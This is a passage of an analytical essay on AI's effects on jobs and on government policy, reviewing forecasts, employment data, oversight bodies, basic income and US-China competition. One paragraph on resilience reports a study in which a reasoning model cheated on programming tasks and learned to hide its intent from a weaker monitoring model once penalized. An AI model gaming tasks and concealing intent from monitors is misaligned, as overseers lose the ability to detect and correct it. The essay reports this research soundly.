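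They also rated longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the environment changes while the model works and whether mistakes are irreversible. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would suggest, which supports Osoba and Welser's emphasis on chaos. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, so chaos may delay automation without preventing it, although even the messiest tasks were much more orderly than a classroom.

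METR's results measure how long a task takes, while response time is how soon a worker must act, so the results don't directly test response time. An accountant may have two weeks to complete a review that takes 40 hours. The distant deadline gives an AI system time to check its work, but the length of the review gives it more chances to make mistakes. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete 10 steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Osoba and Welser considered only the advantage of a long deadline, so they may have made jobs like accounting look easier to automate than they are.

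### Employment since 2019

Broady and colleagues compared some of these forecasts with later employment. They started with the 40 occupations to which Microsoft researchers had found AI most applicable and the 40 to which they had found it least applicable. The Microsoft researchers had analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to see which work activities it could help with or perform. Broady and colleagues matched 70 of these 80 occupations with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and tracked U.S. employment in them from 2019 to 2024.

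Employment fell by an average of 3% in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, but rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. The number of telemarketers, at the top of the risk ranking, fell by 51%, while the number of firefighting supervisors, near the bottom, rose by 35%. Frey and Osborne's probabilities therefore separated the low-risk group from the others, but the high-risk group did no worse than the moderate-risk one. The averages give every occupation equal weight, so the high-risk average was raised by a 131% increase in the number of models, such as fashion models. Without them, the high-risk group also declined by about 6%.

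Copilot's usefulness in an occupation did not predict job losses. Total employment grew by about 4% in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable.

These occupations come from the two ends of Microsoft's scale, so they do not represent the whole economy. The pandemic also disrupted employment during this period for reasons unrelated to AI, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the changes. Their data end in 2024, before AI systems could work for hours without help.

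Some of the study's occupations bear on Osoba and Welser's framework, although it includes no accountants, assemblers or schoolteachers. Osoba and Welser described firefighting and surgery as highly chaotic, and the numbers of firefighting supervisors and oral surgeons both grew. They did not classify telemarketers or technical writers. Telemarketers seem to belong with assemblers because they follow a script and respond within seconds. Their decline fits the framework, though telemarketing had been shrinking for years. Technical writers arguably resemble accountants because their work is predictable and their deadlines are long. Their number grew by 9%.

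The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.4 million accountants and auditors in 2019 and nearly 1.6 million in 2024, and expected further growth. This is consistent with the ranking, since accountants may be using AI as a tool. The Copilot data are a bigger problem for the framework, because they put college teachers of business, economics and library science among the 40 occupations where AI was most applicable, but not accountants. Still, preparing a lecture is easier for AI than managing a room full of children, and people can find Copilot useful for a job that it couldn't do alone.

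AI's effects may appear first among young people looking for work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They found that between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

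Young software developers were among the workers most affected by the decline. Osoba and Welser did not place software development in their ranking, but it seems to combine high chaos with a long response time, since its problems vary and its deadlines are days or weeks away. They were unsure about that combination. If AI caused the decline, it affected this kind of work sooner than their ranking implies.

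Critics of this explanation point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt junior staff in the same occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed. Slower hiring could do considerable harm before layoffs increased.

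There was no mass unemployment by late 2026. HRD America reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

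The count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace people gradually without announcing it. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work, as Broady and colleagues note of technology companies' layoffs in 2026. In the opening note to Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist warns against exaggerating the immediate disruption or underestimating the long-term effect, since businesses and labor markets adjust more slowly than AI improves. OpenAI has an interest in how people see this question, but the history of driverless cars supports the point about delay.

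## What governments were advised to do, and what they did

Osoba and Welser end their paper with four themes, each pairing a problem with a response. They advised governments to acquire expertise in AI, keep society working when AI fails, prepare for disruption that outpaces policy and invest heavily in American leadership. Several later policies resemble this advice, but nothing suggests the paper prompted them.

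### Expertise in government

Osoba and Welser wanted governments to have their own AI experts, because officials who don't understand the software can't judge its benefits or dangers. For example, a city that connects its cameras and traffic lights to AI may notice accidents sooner, but it also gives attackers more devices to hijack and more data to poison.

The main American body for this is a small institute that the Commerce Department set up in 2023 to test advanced models. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April 2026, his successor resigned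 within months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked the center to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to political interference with its findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

CAISSI can't make a company submit a model, and it can't block a release. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would give the center a basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

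That same month, Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a large role in testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The government then asks the developers of covered models for up to 30 days' access before they release those models to selected partners. The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

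Participation is voluntary, and the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but still had not released it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The order partly matches Osoba and Welser's advice, because the NSA has plenty of technical expertise. But the order's test covers only one kind of danger, and the secrecy makes it hard to judge the work.

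Recruitment has been unsteady. The Biden administration hired more than 200 AI specialists, many of whom lost their jobs in the staff cuts of early 2025. That December, the Trump administration announced a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The proposals differ in how much expertise the government would need. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave testing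 to independent organizations. MONITOR would require approval before each release, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Osoba and Welser recommended, but $10 million a year would pay for few resident evaluators. It is also the least finished. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, were still asking experts for comments when they published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

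### Reliance on AI and resilience

A society that relies on AI may cope badly when the AI fails. One reason is deskilling, since people who no longer do a task can't easily take it over. Another is automation bias, which may lead a driver whose navigation system has been right a thousand times to follow it past a "road closed" sign. People also get less practice at catching a machine's mistakes as it becomes more reliable.

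Automated systems can also fail too fast for anyone to step in. Osoba and Welser's example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed its instructions to sell at a pace of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs, also following their instructions, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

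Osoba and Welser give two reasons for caution about using a cleverer program to supervise other programs. First, an automated regulator may need to be as complex as the system it regulates, because it has to recognize and counter whatever that system might do. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made a similar argument in the 1950s. Second, a regulator that complex could fail in unexpected ways, so it would need a regulator of its own, which would need another.

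The end of the Flash Crash suggests that this argument has limits. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause mechanism was far simpler than the trading programs. It didn't need information about their strategies, because it only checked whether pending orders would move the price too far and, if so, stopped all trading. This works where stopping is safe, as it usually is on an exchange but not for an aircraft in flight.

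A regulator that must let the system keep running has a harder task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested such a regulator in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* by using an older, weaker model to look for cheating by a stronger one on programming tasks. The weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions. The regulator therefore did not have to be as capable as what it regulated. But when the researchers penalized the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing that intention. This supports Osoba and Welser's worry that the regulator itself would need watching.

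Osoba and Welser's own remedies rely more on people. They suggested listing where society depends on AI, requiring disclosure, keeping less-automated fallbacks ready, and having people audit the systems and review decisions.

The US government has listed some of its AI uses. A December 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of them, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The inventories for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. They leave out intelligence agencies and the Pentagon's individual uses, which matter most to national security. They also don't show what would stop working if a system failed. White House guidance from April 2025 comes closer to the advice about fallbacks and human review. It gave agencies until April 2026 to arrange human oversight and fail-safes for AI that affects people's rights or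 safety, though agencies can grant waivers.

Audits of AI companies are only beginning. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that relies on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and put minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The audits will cover the companies' models rather than the hospitals, banks and agencies that depend on them.

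The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human review. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, it requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and override or stop them. Those people must also keep automation bias in mind. For remote facial recognition, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

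Experiments give some reason to doubt that reviewers will catch errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnose written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, though all were free to ignore the advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found that experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

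Both experiments included far more errors than a good system would make, so they show how people respond to a wrong suggestion rather than how often review fails in practice. The Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists using AI found more cancers, shows that the combination can work well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. This is a problem for laws that require human review, because the review may become less valuable as AI systems improve.

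RAND returned to the subject in July 2026. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack, no matter how good their safety devices are. Jackson also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

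Osoba and Welser treated resilience mainly as protection, while Jackson argues that it is also a competitive advantage. Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI. One starts two years earlier but loses $40 billion a year to accidents and misuse, while the other loses $20 billion. The second country catches up in total net gains eight years after the first started, then pulls ahead. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and assume large benefits, so they show only that resilience could decide the competition.

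### Basic income and adaptive regulation

Osoba and Welser thought AI might disrupt work faster than governments could respond. They suggested considering a basic income and adaptive regulation (rules that governments can revise as the technology changes).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly funded one of the largest American trials of cash payments, which began in late 2020. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Compared with the control group, those who received $1,000 were two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their annual income excluding the payments was about $1,500 lower, but they received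 $11,400 a year more in payments, which left them about $9,900 ahead. They spent much of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

The trial shows that most people keep working when they receive a modest, temporary income, but not what would happen if everyone received one. Payments to every adult could affect rents, wages and taxes, unlike payments to 1,000 people spread over two states. People might also behave differently if they expected the money to last for life. And the trial took place when jobs were fairly easy to find, so it provides little evidence about people whose occupation has disappeared. Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spends.

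The United States has no national basic income, and Iowa and South Dakota have banned local programs. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but the amount, $1,000 in 2025, is too small to live on. The Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in November 2025. Its government wanted to help with living costs and slow emigration, not to prepare for AI.

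Regulation has been hard to keep current. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out the following year. Lawmakers had to add such rules before passing the act in 2024. The final version is more adaptable, since the Commission can add high-risk uses to the list without a new law. But flexible wording doesn't help when technical standards aren't ready, which is partly why the human-oversight rules were delayed.

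Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as designed to adapt, and it would let the regulator limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. But Hashim points out that most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to stop a model, would take 18 months to come into effect. If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, as METR found it did from 2019 to 2025, it would grow about sixfold in that time.

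### American leadership

Osoba and Welser warned that the United States could not assume it would lead in AI. They called for investment on a "race-to-the-moon" scale and for attracting foreign talent.

Investment has reached that scale, but most of the money is private. The Apollo program cost about $260 billion in 2020 dollars over more than a decade. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on data centers for AI. Public efforts are smaller. Congress provided about $53 billion for chip factories and research in 2022. The Genesis Mission brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI in science, according to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. In October 2026 the White House announced that 15 universities in the Southeast and nearby states would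 share computing infrastructure. *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) reports that they had already invested $1 billion between them.

Osoba and Welser were right that the United States had strong foreign competition, at least from China. How close China is depends on the measure. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, in a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American ones on harder tests since 2023. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind, but many of them were free to download, which helps them spread.

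The claim that the United States had "ceded dominance" in high-performance computing was reasonable in 2017 but soon outdated. In November of that year, China had the world's two fastest known supercomputers and 202 of the top 500, compared with 143 for the United States. An American machine took first place in June 2018, and American machines have held it most of the time since. China has largely stopped submitting its newest machines to the ranking, so the gap is uncertain.

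For AI, data centers now matter more than that ranking. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than the countries' total capacity, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

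American export controls have contributed to the gap. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips there in return for a share of the revenue. Some chips may also be reaching China in violation of the controls. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he denied knowing about the diversion.

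Osoba and Welser saw immigration as the main way to secure talent, but American policy has moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on most new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers abroad. A leading AI company can easily afford that for a star researcher, but a university or a young company often can't. Since early 2026 the lottery for these visas has also favored better-paid applicants, which helps senior researchers and hurts recent graduates. The administration has barred or restricted travelers from dozens of countries, including Iran, which has long sent engineering students to American universities.

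The available data suggest that the United States keeps foreign researchers more easily than it attracts new ones. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did in 2025. But the *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The visa changes may explain part of the recent drop, but not the decline before 2025.

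China has also become better at training and keeping its own researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China. A more welcoming American visa policy could have attracted some of them, but only if they had wanted to leave.
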